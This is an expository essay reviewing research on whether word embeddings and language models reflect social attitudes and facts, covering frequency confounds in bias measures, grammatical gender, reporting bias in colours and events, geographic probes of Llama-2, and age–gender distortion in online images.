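| Controlling for | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
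| Nothing | 0.23* | 0.23* | −0.19* | −0.23* | −0.19* |
| Standard controls | 0.22* | 0.14* | −0.10* | −0.18* | −0.12* |
| Black share of population | 0.12* | 0.16* | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Black share of names | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

All five correlations are significant and remain so with the controls that social scientists normally use, but three have the wrong sign. Areas with a higher anti-Black score had more implicit and explicit bias, yet less racial resentment, less opposition to affirmative action and less segregation. A team that had looked only at implicit and explicit bias could have announced a new way to measure prejudice.

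The last row controls only for the proportion of names in an area's tweets that are Black, and none of the five relationships remains significant. This proportion closely follows the size of the local Black population, with one accounting for more than half of the variance in the other. A researcher could easily have mistaken the score for a measure of attitudes, when it mostly reflected the size of that population.

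Demography may also explain the odd signs. The implicit bias figure is the average score of everyone in the area who took the test, and Black test-takers show less pro-white bias on average. An area with few Black residents will therefore tend to have a higher figure, even if its white residents are no more prejudiced than those elsewhere. The measure of opposition to affirmative action includes only white respondents, so it isn't affected in this way.

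### How a rare name comes to look unpleasant

People use positive words more often than negative ones, so unpleasant words tend to be rarer than pleasant ones. Embeddings place words partly by frequency, which puts rare words closer to each other whatever they mean. A rare name therefore ends up closer to the unpleasant words than a common name does, even if nobody writes anything bad about people with that name. Local tweets contain few Black names where few Black people live, so those names end up closer to the unpleasant words and the anti-Black score rises.

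The training procedure may have made this worse. Continued training moves a name's vector only when the name appears in the new tweets. If a name occurs twice in an area's 500,000 tweets, its vector stays close to its baseline position while the vectors of the common words around it move, so that area's score can hardly reflect how local people write about their Black neighbours.

Four invented areas show how leaving out name frequency creates a false relationship.

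| Area | Black share of names | WEAT score | Implicit bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 0.9 | 0.40 |
| B | 5% | 0.7 | 0.36 |
| C | 25% | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| D | 25% | 0.3 | 0.34 |

Across the four areas, score and bias correlate at 0.74. But A and B have the same share of Black names, as do C and D. The area with the higher score has more bias in the first pair and less bias in the second, by the same amount. When a regression includes the share of Black names, the coefficient for the score is exactly zero. Without that variable, the regression attributes the whole difference in bias between the two pairs to the score.

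The real relationships were weaker, but moderate correlations are enough. The published correlation between the score and implicit bias is 0.23. Suppose the Black share of names correlates at −0.6 with the score and at −0.32 with implicit bias. The regression formula given earlier for affluence and education then gives a coefficient of (0.23 − 0.6 × 0.32) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0.06, which matches the table of results.

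Van Loon and colleagues overstate the result for segregation when they conclude that name frequency explains all the correlations. The segregation coefficient is −0.12 with the standard controls and remains −0.12 when name frequency is included, although it is no longer statistically significant. The true coefficient for explicit bias, estimated at 0.10, may not be zero either, since 214 areas are too few to detect a weak relationship reliably.

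The regression also cannot prove the mechanism. In a city with few Black residents, tweets containing Black names might be about suspects in the news more often than about friends and classmates. The names would really occur in more negative contexts, and controlling for their frequency would remove this true association along with the false one. One could settle the matter by shuffling the words of each area's tweets and retraining the embeddings. Shuffling destroys every association but leaves each word's frequency unchanged, so any score that remains must come from frequency.

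### Bias in shuffled text

In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) ran this test for gender. They shuffled English Wikipedia five times, trained embeddings on each version and measured whether words were closer to eight female or eight male words. Shuffling removes real gender associations, so every word should score zero. Yet common words scored as male with both skip-gram and GloVe, and the effect was large for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. With GloVe, rare words scored as female. The likely reason is that male words are more common. "He" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million.

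This could not happen under Ethayarajh and colleagues' idealised formula, in which a projection is a log-ratio of co-occurrence rates. Shuffling makes the two rates equal, so the projection would be zero. Valentini and colleagues therefore suggest skipping the embedding and computing the log-ratio directly from the co-occurrence counts. In their tests this measure leaned slightly male but did not clearly depend on frequency. But it is noisy for rare words, and it uses only words that occur near each other, so it misses the second-order similarities that embeddings capture.

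In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) deleted random Wikipedia sentences containing "he" until about 10,000 occurrences of the word remained, compared with more than three million of "she". Because the deletions were random, the contexts of "he" stayed the same on average. In the GloVe embedding, "war" and "battle" nevertheless scored as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" scored as more male than "wrestler". In skip-gram, the distortion affected only common words.

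These reversals are an extreme case, because the real imbalance between "he" and "she" is far smaller than 300 to 1. But the frequencies of names in a city's tweets can easily differ that much. The problem also extends beyond gender. The team got similar results with "African" and "European" and with "rich" and "poor", pairs they took from Kozlowski and colleagues.

Valentini and colleagues propose choosing word lists with similar average frequencies, or duplicating documents until the frequencies match. Van Loon and colleagues recommend controlling for frequency in the regression or using embeddings designed not to depend on it. Each remedy has drawbacks for comparing cities. Matching Black names with equally rare white names could introduce age or class differences between the people who have them. Duplicating tweets balances the counts but adds no information, since a name that occurs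 in 20 tweets still has only 20 different contexts.

### Gender gaps in 99 countries

The match in *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* looks more trustworthy because the paper's word sets mostly correlated with statistics on related subjects. Scott Friedman and three co-authors presented it at a workshop in Florence in August 2019, before the work on shuffled text, though it appeared in an online archive only in January 2026. They trained skip-gram embeddings on English-language tweets from 99 countries, the 50 US states and Washington, D.C. Women tended to have more political power in countries where words about government were more feminine (R² = 0.28), and to earn less relative to men in states where words about threats were more feminine (R² = 0.51).

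The published tables contain 207 such comparisons between a set of words and a statistic. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would make about ten significant. The two headline results easily pass a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests and here requires an R² of about 0.13 for the countries and 0.24 for the states.

But the correction is too lenient. The researchers list threat and crime words among their materials for the international comparison, but the table for countries includes neither, so they probably ran more tests than they published. They also let an algorithm drop words from each set to improve the fit in a fifth of the countries, then calculated R² on all the countries, including that fifth.

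The study's control shows the inflation. The researchers repeated the international analysis with four sets of random words, which gives 72 comparisons. In 18 of them R² was 0.05 or more, which would be significant in a standard test (p < 0.04), but only two or three such results would be expected by chance. The 18 results are not independent, since many of the statistics measure similar things, but they show that the standard thresholds are unreliable here. The highest R² for random words was 0.09, so the result for government words still stands out. It is also plausible, because countries with more women ministers will produce more tweets in which "minister" occurs near "she".

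Other correlations look less specific. Women's share of professional and technical jobs correlated with all nine word sets in the table, including those for illness and excellence, with R² between 0.12 and 0.27. A more general factor, such as national wealth or the kind of people who tweet in English, probably affects many of the scores.

The researchers did not control for frequency. Their collections ranged from 98,000 tweets for Mauritius to a cap of 10 million, and their formula does not scale word vectors to the same length, which gives common words more weight. The random words are a weak safeguard against frequency effects because most words in any vocabulary are rare, and the distortion in skip-gram affects common ones. Random words with the same frequencies as "government" and "minister" would be a better control.

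### Twenty-five languages

English tweets represent countries such as Japan or Brazil poorly. *Gender stereotypes are reflected in the distributional structure of 25 languages* (Lewis and Lupyan, 2020) instead used the main language of each country. Lewis and Lupyan measured how strongly each language's embedding associates men with careers and women with family, and compared this with Implicit Association Test results from about 657,000 people in 39 countries. The correlation was 0.48 for embeddings of Wikipedia and 0.50 for embeddings of film and television subtitles, which covered 20 languages. Neither set of embeddings correlated significantly with what people said when asked directly (0.34 and −0.08).

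Two collections of text and two outside measures make four tests, so a Bonferroni correction would require p < 0.0125. The two significant results narrowly miss this threshold, at about 0.014 and 0.02. However, when Lewis and Lupyan used only Wikipedia articles originally written in each language, the correlation rose to 0.60 (p = 0.002), which is hard to dismiss as a chance result of running several tests. A bigger problem is that some of the 25 languages, such as Danish, Swedish and Norwegian, are closely related and spoken in similar countries, so together they provide less evidence than 25 independent cases would.

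A country's median age predicted its implicit bias better than its language did, with a correlation of 0.61. Richer countries also had stronger associations in their text. Lewis and Lupyan report that language still predicted implicit bias after they controlled for age and national income, but they did not control for word frequency.

Everyone took the test in English, which could be another confounder. If people react less strongly to words in a language they know less well, countries with better English would show more implicit bias, and many of those countries are rich. Lewis and Lupyan argue instead that testing in English made a link with the local language harder to find.

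Their comparison of British and American English avoids most of these problems because nearly everyone spoke English and the two countries are similarly wealthy. They registered their prediction in advance. Across 31 tests on topics such as "rich–poor" and "urban–rural", the difference between the dialects correlated at 0.3 with the difference between British and American respondents. With only 31 points, the p-value was about 0.10. A model of individual respondents gave a clearer result in the predicted direction (t = −2.88), but it used only about 49 British results per topic.

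*Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* (Napp, 2023) extended the method to about 80 languages and found stronger stereotypes in the text of richer and more individualistic countries. A one-standard-deviation increase in national income was associated with a 0.54 increase in the stereotype score. The career–family score was 0.042 for English (representing the United States) and −0.003 for Bengali (representing Bangladesh).

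Differences in the amount of text could produce this pattern without any difference in attitudes. A small corpus gives noisy vectors, which separate words less clearly and push average associations towards zero. Napp also machine-translated the word lists, and translation errors in less common languages would have the same effect. Napp acknowledges that the volume of text varies with development, and the result did hold among OECD countries, most of which are rich. One could check by measuring pairs such as "aunt" and "uncle", which are gendered by definition. If these words also separate less clearly in the Bengali embedding, its low score is weak evidence about attitudes in Bangladesh.

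### Grammatical gender

In Spanish, the word for moon is feminine and the word for sun is masculine, while in German the genders are reversed. Articles and adjectives agree with the noun, so "luna" (moon) appears near some of the same words as "mujer" (woman), such as "la", even if no one thinks of the moon as a woman. Lewis and Lupyan used FastText, as did Napp. This embedding method also builds vectors from pieces of words, so a shared ending such as "-a" can directly make the vectors of feminine nouns more similar.

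The effects of grammatical gender can exceed the social ones. In *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, McCurdy and Serbetçi (2020) trained embeddings on the same subtitles in four languages. In English, the association of men with careers and women with family had a WEAT effect size of 1.6. In German and Spanish, that association was not significant, but masculine nouns were associated with men and feminine nouns with women with an effect size of 1.9, close to the maximum of 2. When the researchers replaced every word with its dictionary form, which removes the gender markings, the grammatical effect almost disappeared.

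Grammatical gender could distort a comparison between countries. Suppose it moves each masculine noun 0.05 towards the male words and each feminine noun 0.05 towards the female words. If five of eight career words are masculine and six of eight family words are feminine, career words shift by an average of 0.0125 towards men and family words by 0.025 towards women. The stereotype score then rises by 0.0375, nearly as much as the gap between English and Bengali in Napp's data. Napp controlled for how gendered each language is, but that control cannot account for which career and family words are feminine.

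Lewis and Lupyan reduced the problem by comparing words for men with the masculine form of a word and words for women with the feminine form when both exist, as with "niños" and "niñas". This does not help with "familia", which has only one gender. But speakers of the 12 languages with grammatical gender had about the same implicit bias as speakers of the other 13. So grammar more likely added noise to their correlation than created it, although 25 languages are too few to rule out a moderate difference between the groups.

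The same comparison casts doubt on the stronger claim that gendered languages shape prejudice against women. *Gender prejudice is more common in languages with grammatical genders* (Young, 2020) reports on a study that drew this conclusion from text in 45 languages. If speakers of gendered languages show no more bias when tested than speakers of other languages, the difference in the text may be partly due to grammar.

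Lewis and Lupyan found more implicit bias where more job titles have separate male and female forms, like "waiter" and "waitress" (r = 0.57). They also measured how gendered the job words were in each embedding, ignoring whether a word leaned male or female. This second measure is especially sensitive to word frequency. In FastText, changing the frequency of "he" shifts words of all frequencies in the same direction. Subtracting family words from career words largely cancels such a shift, but the shift can raise an average that ignores direction, making the job words appear more gendered.

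Several teams have tried to remove grammar from embeddings. Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019), in *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?*, found that standard debiasing methods fail, but that neutralising the gender of the surrounding words before training works if one has a good grammatical analyser for the language. *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (2019) corrects the gender axis d after training, by subtracting the part that lies along a grammatical axis g of length 1:

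corrected axis = d − (d·g) g

Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan (2022), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings of Gendered Languages*, removed grammatical gender signals from embeddings of five languages, and the WEAT results then agreed better with implicit bias in the corresponding countries. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) still treats separating grammatical from social gender as essential in newer embeddings, where a word's vector changes with context. Words for people are the hardest case. The Spanish word "enfermera" (nurse) is grammatically feminine and also refers to a woman, so removing grammatical gender can also remove part of the social fact.

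## Colours, violent events and city locations: where the true answer is known

Comparisons of word embeddings with data on occupations and prejudice are hard to interpret because facts about society and beliefs about it influence each other. But people's beliefs don't affect the colour of sheep or the location of Memphis. Researchers know the right answer here, so a mismatch between the text and the facts must come from how people write or how researchers measure.

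### Murders, breathing and plane crashes

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" occurred 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time". People mentioned someone's eyes 18.5 million times and someone's spleen 47,000 times, although nearly everyone has both.

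The comparison of murder with breathing is a little unfair, because "murdered" also describes victims, while hardly anyone writes that air "was breathed". But adding "inhaled" and "exhaled" only raises the count for breathing to 1.9 million, even though everyone breathes thousands of times a day.

Crashes make a better test because official counts exist. The table compares the number of crashes in the United States in 2006 with the number of times phrases such as "car crash" and "car accident" appeared in the web text.

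| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The web text covers many years and countries, so only comparisons between rows are meaningful. Per crash, people wrote about planes about 18,000 times as often as about cars. The count of 83 plane crashes may leave out private planes, but even with another 1,500 crashes the ratio would be over 900. Reporting bias is uneven enough to change the ranking as well as the frequencies. Motorcycles crashed over a thousand times as often as planes but were mentioned less than half as often.

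Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for the bias. The first is the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People mention a blue pencil but seldom a yellow one, because American pencils are usually yellow. The second is that some subjects, such as violent death, interest people however rare they are. Rarity alone doesn't make something worth reporting, since nobody reports an unusual scratch on someone's arm. A researcher therefore cannot correct the counts by assuming that writers over-report everything rare.

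### Black sheep and green bananas

Colour is a popular test of reporting bias because most people agree on the answers. A blog post, *language bias and black sheep* (2016), reports that "black sheep" outnumbers "white sheep" by about 25 to 1 in English, 12 to 1 in German and 3 to 1 in French. In Korean, "white sheep" is more common, by 1.5 to 1. If one sheep in twenty were black, the English ratio would mean that writers mentioned the colour of each black sheep 475 times as often as the colour of each white sheep.

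But most English uses of "black sheep" are probably about disreputable relatives or film titles. The ratio partly measures how popular the idiom is, which would explain why it varies so much between languages. Bananas are a cleaner example, because "green banana" and "yellow banana" are both about fruit. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana".

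*The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) tested whether language models inherit this bias. Online workers rated how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours. The researchers then sorted the objects into those with one typical colour, such as carrots, those with a few, such as apples, and those that can be almost any colour, such as cars. As Grice's principle predicts, writers were least likely to name a colour when it was obvious. A colour word came directly before 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour and 20.3% of mentions of objects that can be almost any colour.

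For each object, the researchers checked whether the colour that most often preceded its name in Google's books was also the one people rated most typical. They matched for 43.9% of the single-colour objects, compared with the 9% expected from guessing among 11 colours, so even these simple counts contain a good deal of information about the world. The best of 14 text-only language models, a version of RoBERTa, got 42.9%. On average, the models' colour rankings correlated at about 0.63 with the book counts but only 0.4 with people's ratings.

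These ratings are good evidence of an object's most typical colour but not of exact proportions. Lemons were rated 73% yellow, although nearly all lemons are yellow. Workers moved a slider for each colour and on average gave some weight to 6.2 colours per object, which spreads the ratings out. The percentages of correct top colours are therefore more trustworthy than the correlations.

People who cannot see colours may have the same difficulty as a text-only model. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites research in which blind people's beliefs about animal colours were consistent with the poor colour information in sighted people's language.

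### Do larger models overcome the bias?

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, repeated the comparison of everyday and violent events with three language models. They used published statistics to estimate how often an American does or experiences various things in a lifetime, from blinking to being murdered. They had each model complete sentences such as "The person is ___" and compared its scores for the verbs with these estimates. On a measure of mismatch that is zero for a perfect match, raw counts from web text scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 3.77. All three models were less accurate than the raw counts, mainly because they overestimated rare events such as dying.

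This test is hard to pass even for a model that has information about what is normal. Few writers would continue "The person is" with "breathing", so a model that predicted text perfectly would reproduce the reporting bias perfectly. Finding out whether it also has that information requires asking it directly what is normal.

In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) did this for colour. They used the 521 objects and prompts beginning "It is known that most bananas have the color", preceded by up to five examples with the right answer. They also compared small and large versions of the same models to test the effect of size, which Shwartz and Choi had not done. The table gives the share of single-colour objects for which each version ranked the right colour first after five examples.

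| Model | Parameters | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 19.7% |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 32.3% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 53.5% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 82.3% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 53.0% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 73.2% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 80.8% |

The largest models got almost twice as many right as the book counts did. Liu and colleagues examined ten of the largest PaLM model's errors and judged only one, a red picnic basket, to be a clear mistake. Larger PaLM models' answers also correlated more with people's ratings and slightly less with the book counts. Without the examples, however, the largest PaLM model's score fell sharply to 53.0%, perhaps because the examples made it clearer that the question was about typical colours.

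These models learned only from text, so the information about a banana's colour must have been there. The book counts include only colours placed directly before a noun. They miss "the bananas had turned yellow" and "a banana-coloured dress", as well as any encyclopedia entry that describes the fruit. Gordon and Van Durme had already pointed out that obvious facts get into text indirectly. For example, "Both my legs hurt" takes for granted that people have two legs. A large model can use such sentences, so its success is evidence that two-word counts summarise the text poorly, not that people state the obvious.

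The problem has not gone away entirely. *Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both overestimated how likely a sheep is to be black. This is a single example chosen to illustrate a new method, and both models are several generations old. The colour of sheep may also be harder for a model to get right than the colour of bananas, because nearly all sentences containing "black sheep" use the phrase as an idiom.

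Other facts are scarcer in text than colours are. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on images and their captions. People who caption a photograph seldom count the objects in it, say which is on the left or mention what is missing. In one collection of two billion captions, an estimated 0.1% contained usable information about spatial relations, while 3.2% contained the word "black". Open models scored 54 points below people on average in tests of these skills, and training larger models on more captions did not close the gap. Asking annotators for the missing details did help. Kamath and colleagues left colour out because it is easier to learn, since black looks similar on shoes and on a horse. The models they studied most closely date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores do not describe current systems. But the finding about captions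 still applies, because it concerns how people write captions and does not depend on the size of the model.

### A map from three newspapers

A city's location can influence a text even if the text never states it. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tried to reconstruct the map of the United States from newspaper articles. They chose 50 large cities and used latent semantic analysis, an older relative of word embeddings. This method starts from a table of words and the paragraphs they appear in, then compresses it to 300 numbers per word.

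The researchers calculated the cosine for every pair of cities, then used multidimensional scaling to arrange the cities on a flat surface with similar ones close together. They did this without using geographic coordinates, then compared the arrangement with the real map. They also had 28 students from the Memphis area mark the same cities on a sheet of paper. The table shows how well each newspaper's map correlated with the real one and with the students' average.

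| Newspaper | Real map | Students' map |
|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| *Los Angeles Times* | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| *New York Times* | 0.28 | 0.34 |

All the correlations are statistically significant, but the maps are rough. Even the best accounts for only 28% of the variation in the cities' positions. The students' map correlated at 0.56 with the real one, and their longitudes and latitudes, taken separately, correlated much more strongly (0.81 and 0.83) than the newspapers' did (0.29 to 0.61). The method also cannot distinguish north from south or east from west, since a mirror image of the map fits the cosines equally well.

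Newspaper style could have produced some of the match. Articles often begin with a city and its state, which would draw Memphis and Nashville together even if the articles had nothing else in common. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore repeated the analysis on the trillion words of web text, counting only how often two city names occurred within a few words of each other. The correlation with the real map was 0.32. Jones's *Reconstructing Maps from Text* found that standard methods could rebuild a map only if the city names occurred together. By contrast, the circle of months reappeared in Karkada and colleagues' embedding even after they deleted every co-occurrence of month names. Seasons affect the use of many words, but perhaps too few words vary as smoothly from Boston to San Diego to reproduce the map in the same way.

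The same study illustrates reporting bias. Louwerse and Zwaan expected newspapers to mention large cities more often, and the number of mentions did correlate with population, at 0.85 in the *Wall Street Journal* and 0.84 in the *New York Times*. But New York is an outlier on both measures. Without it, the correlation between population and the published counts for the *New York Times* is below 0.5, while the correlation between population and the students' average guesses is still above 0.8. The newspaper mentioned Boston 1,679 times and Los Angeles 932 times, although Los Angeles had six times as many people. Atlanta, which hosted the Olympic Games in 1996, got almost as many mentions as Los Angeles.

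In one set of articles, the words that appear near a city's name give a rough idea of where the city is, but the number of times it is mentioned is a poor guide to its size. The number of mentions depends on what editors find interesting, whereas an article on Fort Worth is likely to mention nearby Dallas whatever the story is about.

### Coordinates inside language models

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, obtained much more accurate maps. They ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, and recorded the model's internal numbers for each name. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts a fact from those numbers:

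latitude = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the model's numbers for a place, and n is 4,096 in the smallest version. The researchers fit the weights w using the latitudes of some places, with a penalty on large weights, and then apply the formula to other places. An R² of 1 means the predictions for those other places are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than predicting the average latitude for every place.

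The R² for places rose from 0.88 in the smallest model to 0.91 in the largest. For the death years of 37,539 historical figures, it rose from 0.79 to 0.84. Gurnee and Tegmark conclude that the models contain more than superficial statistics and have "basic ingredients of a world model". But they did not test how much of this accuracy a word embedding, which is made entirely of such statistics, would achieve.

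Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, made this comparison on the same places and people. For names with several words, Barenholtz averaged the words' vectors. Another set of vectors had an entry for each Wikipedia article instead of each word, which kept Paris in France separate from Paris in Texas. The table gives results for the places and people that have an entry in this set, and the typical errors are medians.

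| Source of the numbers | R², latitude and longitude | Typical error | R², year of death | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word embedding | 0.48, 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79, 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia, a small language model | 0.77, 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2, smallest version | 0.89, 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

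An ordinary word embedding accounts for about half of the variation in where places are and when people died. The article vectors do as well as the smallest Llama-2 on year of death. The comparison unfairly favours them, because each name is already matched to the right place or person and the list of places comes from their training text. Still, they are fixed vectors learned from neighbouring words and links, so associations with those words and links must contain most of the information required by the probe.

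The R² values make the maps look better than they are. The GloVe probe typically misses by about the distance from London to Cairo. The article vectors match Pythia on R², but their typical error is twice as large. R² depends heavily on the largest errors, so a high score mostly requires putting places on the right side of the world. Barenholtz found that giving every place the average coordinates of its country would produce an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude.

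Gurnee and Tegmark anticipated this problem. If a model's numbers only indicated which country a place is in, the probe could learn each country's coordinates from the training examples and still produce a convincing map. To check, they left one country at a time out of the training examples. They measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to a place's true location than its own prediction was. For the largest model, this rose from 7% to 16%, still far below the 50% expected by chance. Predictions for the missing country tended to be in the right direction but at the wrong distance. They regard this as weak evidence that the model represents space itself.

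When Barenholtz left whole continents out of the training data, every set of vectors did worse on them than guessing the average. This is a severe test, because a probe trained without the Americas has seen almost no longitudes like theirs. Within countries, predicted and actual latitudes correlated at only 0.06 for GloVe and 0.35 for Llama-2. But when Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's vectors that predicted the country and trained a new probe on the rest, the correlation rose to 0.55. The first probe evidently missed some of the local detail in the vectors, because a probe trained to reduce its total error concentrates on the large differences between countries.

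### What a probe finds and distances do not show

A trained probe and a map made from distances answer different questions. Suppose three cities have these vectors, in which the first two numbers reflect what the cities are known for and the third reflects whether they are in the east (1) or the west (−1):

A = (10, 0, 1), B = (0, 10, 1), C = (10, 0, −1)

The cosine between A and C is 0.98, and between A and B it is 0.01. Anyone who looked only at distances would put A next to C, on the wrong side of the country. A probe with the weights 0, 0 and 1 would place all three correctly, because it uses only the third component, which encodes location but makes up a tiny part of each vector.

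A good probe result means that the vectors contain enough information to work out the answer once the probe has been trained on thousands of correct ones. Even then, places close together in the embedding may be far apart on the map. The bias measures in earlier sections are more like these distances than like a probe, because WEAT and gender projections use word lists that researchers choose in advance and don't fit hundreds of weights to a census. A probe trained on women's share of occupations might predict that share very well without changing where "nurse" falls on the gender axis.

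Part of the apparent difference between colours and cities is a difference in method. The striking failures with colour come from simple counts and sentence completions, whereas the striking successes with geography come from trained probes. When Paik and colleagues trained probes on about 300 objects, the text-only models' correlation with people's ratings of unseen objects was about 0.55, compared with about 0.4 for sentence completion. CLIP, trained on images as well as text, reached 0.64. The newspaper maps, which used no probe, were far less accurate than the probe-based maps from Llama-2.

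### Why "only culture" is too strong

The rest of the difference comes from how a fact affects what people write. A sheep's whiteness changes little else in a story about sheep, so it leaves hardly any trace unless the writer mentions it. A town's location affects which rivers, teams, companies and politicians appear in articles about it, and can even affect the spelling. Barenholtz found that the words with vectors most similar to the names of places further east included British spellings such as "learnt", "organising" and "centred". Places further west were closer to "ucla" and "purdue", the American universities. The year of a person's death leaves similar indirect traces, because people who lived at the same time share wars, rulers and occupations.

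In their preprint, Kozlowski and colleagues argued that embeddings reflect shared associations and give no direct information about material realities. The newspaper maps are weak evidence against this, since they match the real locations about as well as they match the students' beliefs. Barenholtz's results are stronger evidence, because few people have any idea where most of the 39,585 places are, or when most of the 37,539 people died, so there is no widely shared belief for the vectors to reflect. The information came from many writers who each knew something about a particular town or person.

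Some of GloVe's success probably comes from cultural associations in place names. An average of word vectors may put "San Miguel" in roughly the right part of the world merely because the name is Spanish. But these associations cannot easily explain why vectors for whole Wikipedia articles do so much better than averages of the word vectors for their titles (an R² of 0.79 for latitude, against 0.61 when both come from the same training run). The article vectors also depend on what people wrote about each place. The general claim that embeddings reflect only culture is therefore false, even if it turns out to be true of techno.

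## Women's ages at work: online images and text compared with the census

Men and women in the American workforce are about the same age, but women in online pictures look much younger than the men. Douglas Guilbeault, Solène Delecourt and Bhargav Srinivasa Desikan documented this mismatch in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, published in *Nature* in October 2025. Most occupation studies compared embeddings with facts that match people's beliefs, but in this case a widespread association seems to contradict the facts.

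### Ages in pictures

The researchers examined 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, Flickr, YouTube and the film database IMDb, according to Walsh's account for the University of California. The images and videos covered 3,495 categories of people. An earlier study, *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024), had taken the same number of categories from a database of English words. These included occupations such as "doctor" and social roles such as "neighbour".

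Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* reports that more than 6,000 online workers judged people's ages from the images. For YouTube, they only sorted people into young and old. The researchers also estimated ages with machine learning, and calculated true ages where they knew a person's birthdate and the date of the picture. Women were younger than men by every method. Mother Jones' *It’s True* (2025) reports that the most common ages were the 20s for women and the 40s and 50s for men. The average ages may differ by much less than these peaks do.

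US census data showed no systematic age difference between working men and women over the past decade. In the few fields with a gap, such as sales and service, the women were older. The age gap in online images was widest for prestigious occupations, such as doctor and chief executive, and for those where men earn much more than women.

Even without the census, agreement between the five platforms would not confirm that working women are younger, because the platforms can share the same distortions. Guilbeault told Mother Jones that Google tends to show what people are most likely to click on, and that IMDb reflects whom the entertainment industry hires. The mismatch with the census is also unusual for a gender stereotype. *Gender stereotypes are often accurate but vary in magnitude* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a review by Alice Eagly and Judith Hall of nearly 50 years of research, in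 which people correctly guessed whether men or women were higher on a trait about 85% of the time.

### Faces, celebrities and broad categories

Judging age from faces is a weakness because makeup and filters can make people look younger. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Online images and texts portray women as less experienced than men* (2025) puts the average effect of beauty filters at 5.87 years. If half of the women's pictures had such a filter and none of the men's did, women would look about three years younger on average. That is too little to explain the difference between the 20s and the 40s, and makeup and filters do not affect the true ages on IMDb and Wikipedia.

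However, the people with known birthdates are mostly celebrities, and the number of pictures of each depends on media attention. The celebrity collection in the 2024 study contained 511,946 images of 72,214 people, about seven each. Reporting bias could therefore affect images as well as text. For example, if photographers lost interest in actresses at 40 but followed actors until 60, the women in the pictures would be younger on average than the men, even if the actresses and actors were equally old.

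Neither Google's results nor IMDb's are a sample of the workforce. Guilbeault and colleagues found that the Google images they studied came most often from personal blogs, followed by business, news and stock-photo websites. A stock photo of a doctor may show a model who has never practised medicine. Such pictures can still mislead people about doctors, but a mismatch with the census does not mean that anyone tried and failed to depict the workforce.

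A more serious problem is that the census comparison may be too coarse for the occupations where the age gap in pictures is widest. Published descriptions of the comparison refer to fields such as sales and service, and figures for a broad field could hide age gaps within particular occupations. For example, women entered medicine in large numbers only in recent decades, so the oldest doctors are probably mostly men, which would make female doctors younger on average. Some of the age gap in pictures of high-status jobs may therefore reflect the actual workforce, and measuring how much would require ages for each occupation.

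The census figures also cover only the United States, as an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain points out, whereas people all over the world post pictures online.

### Ages in text

The researchers turned to text partly to rule out makeup and filters as explanations for their results from images. They used nine language models, including GPT-2, trained on text from sources such as Reddit, Google News, Wikipedia and Twitter. Some of the nine are probably static word embeddings, since the team used word2vec and GloVe in 2024 and pretrained versions of both are available for texts of this kind.

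Words for youth were more closely associated with women. Categories such as "secretary" and "intern" were linked with younger women, and "chairman of the board" and "director of research" with older men. Delecourt told Walsh that the team found "exactly the same pattern" as in the images. In *AI and Online Images Are Reflecting Flawed Views of Working Women*, Reese (2025) quotes Guilbeault as saying that the association must be part of how people categorise one another, because it appears even where nobody can see a face.

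But text and pictures may measure different things. Pictures allow a comparison between women and men in the same occupation. A static embedding has only one vector for "intern", so its positions on an age axis and a gender axis cannot show whether female interns are younger than male ones. Suppose 70% of interns are women and the average intern is 22, while 30% of directors are women and the average director is 55. Even if men and women in each job are equally old, "intern" will be more feminine and more youthful than "director" in the text, which matches the facts about the two jobs.

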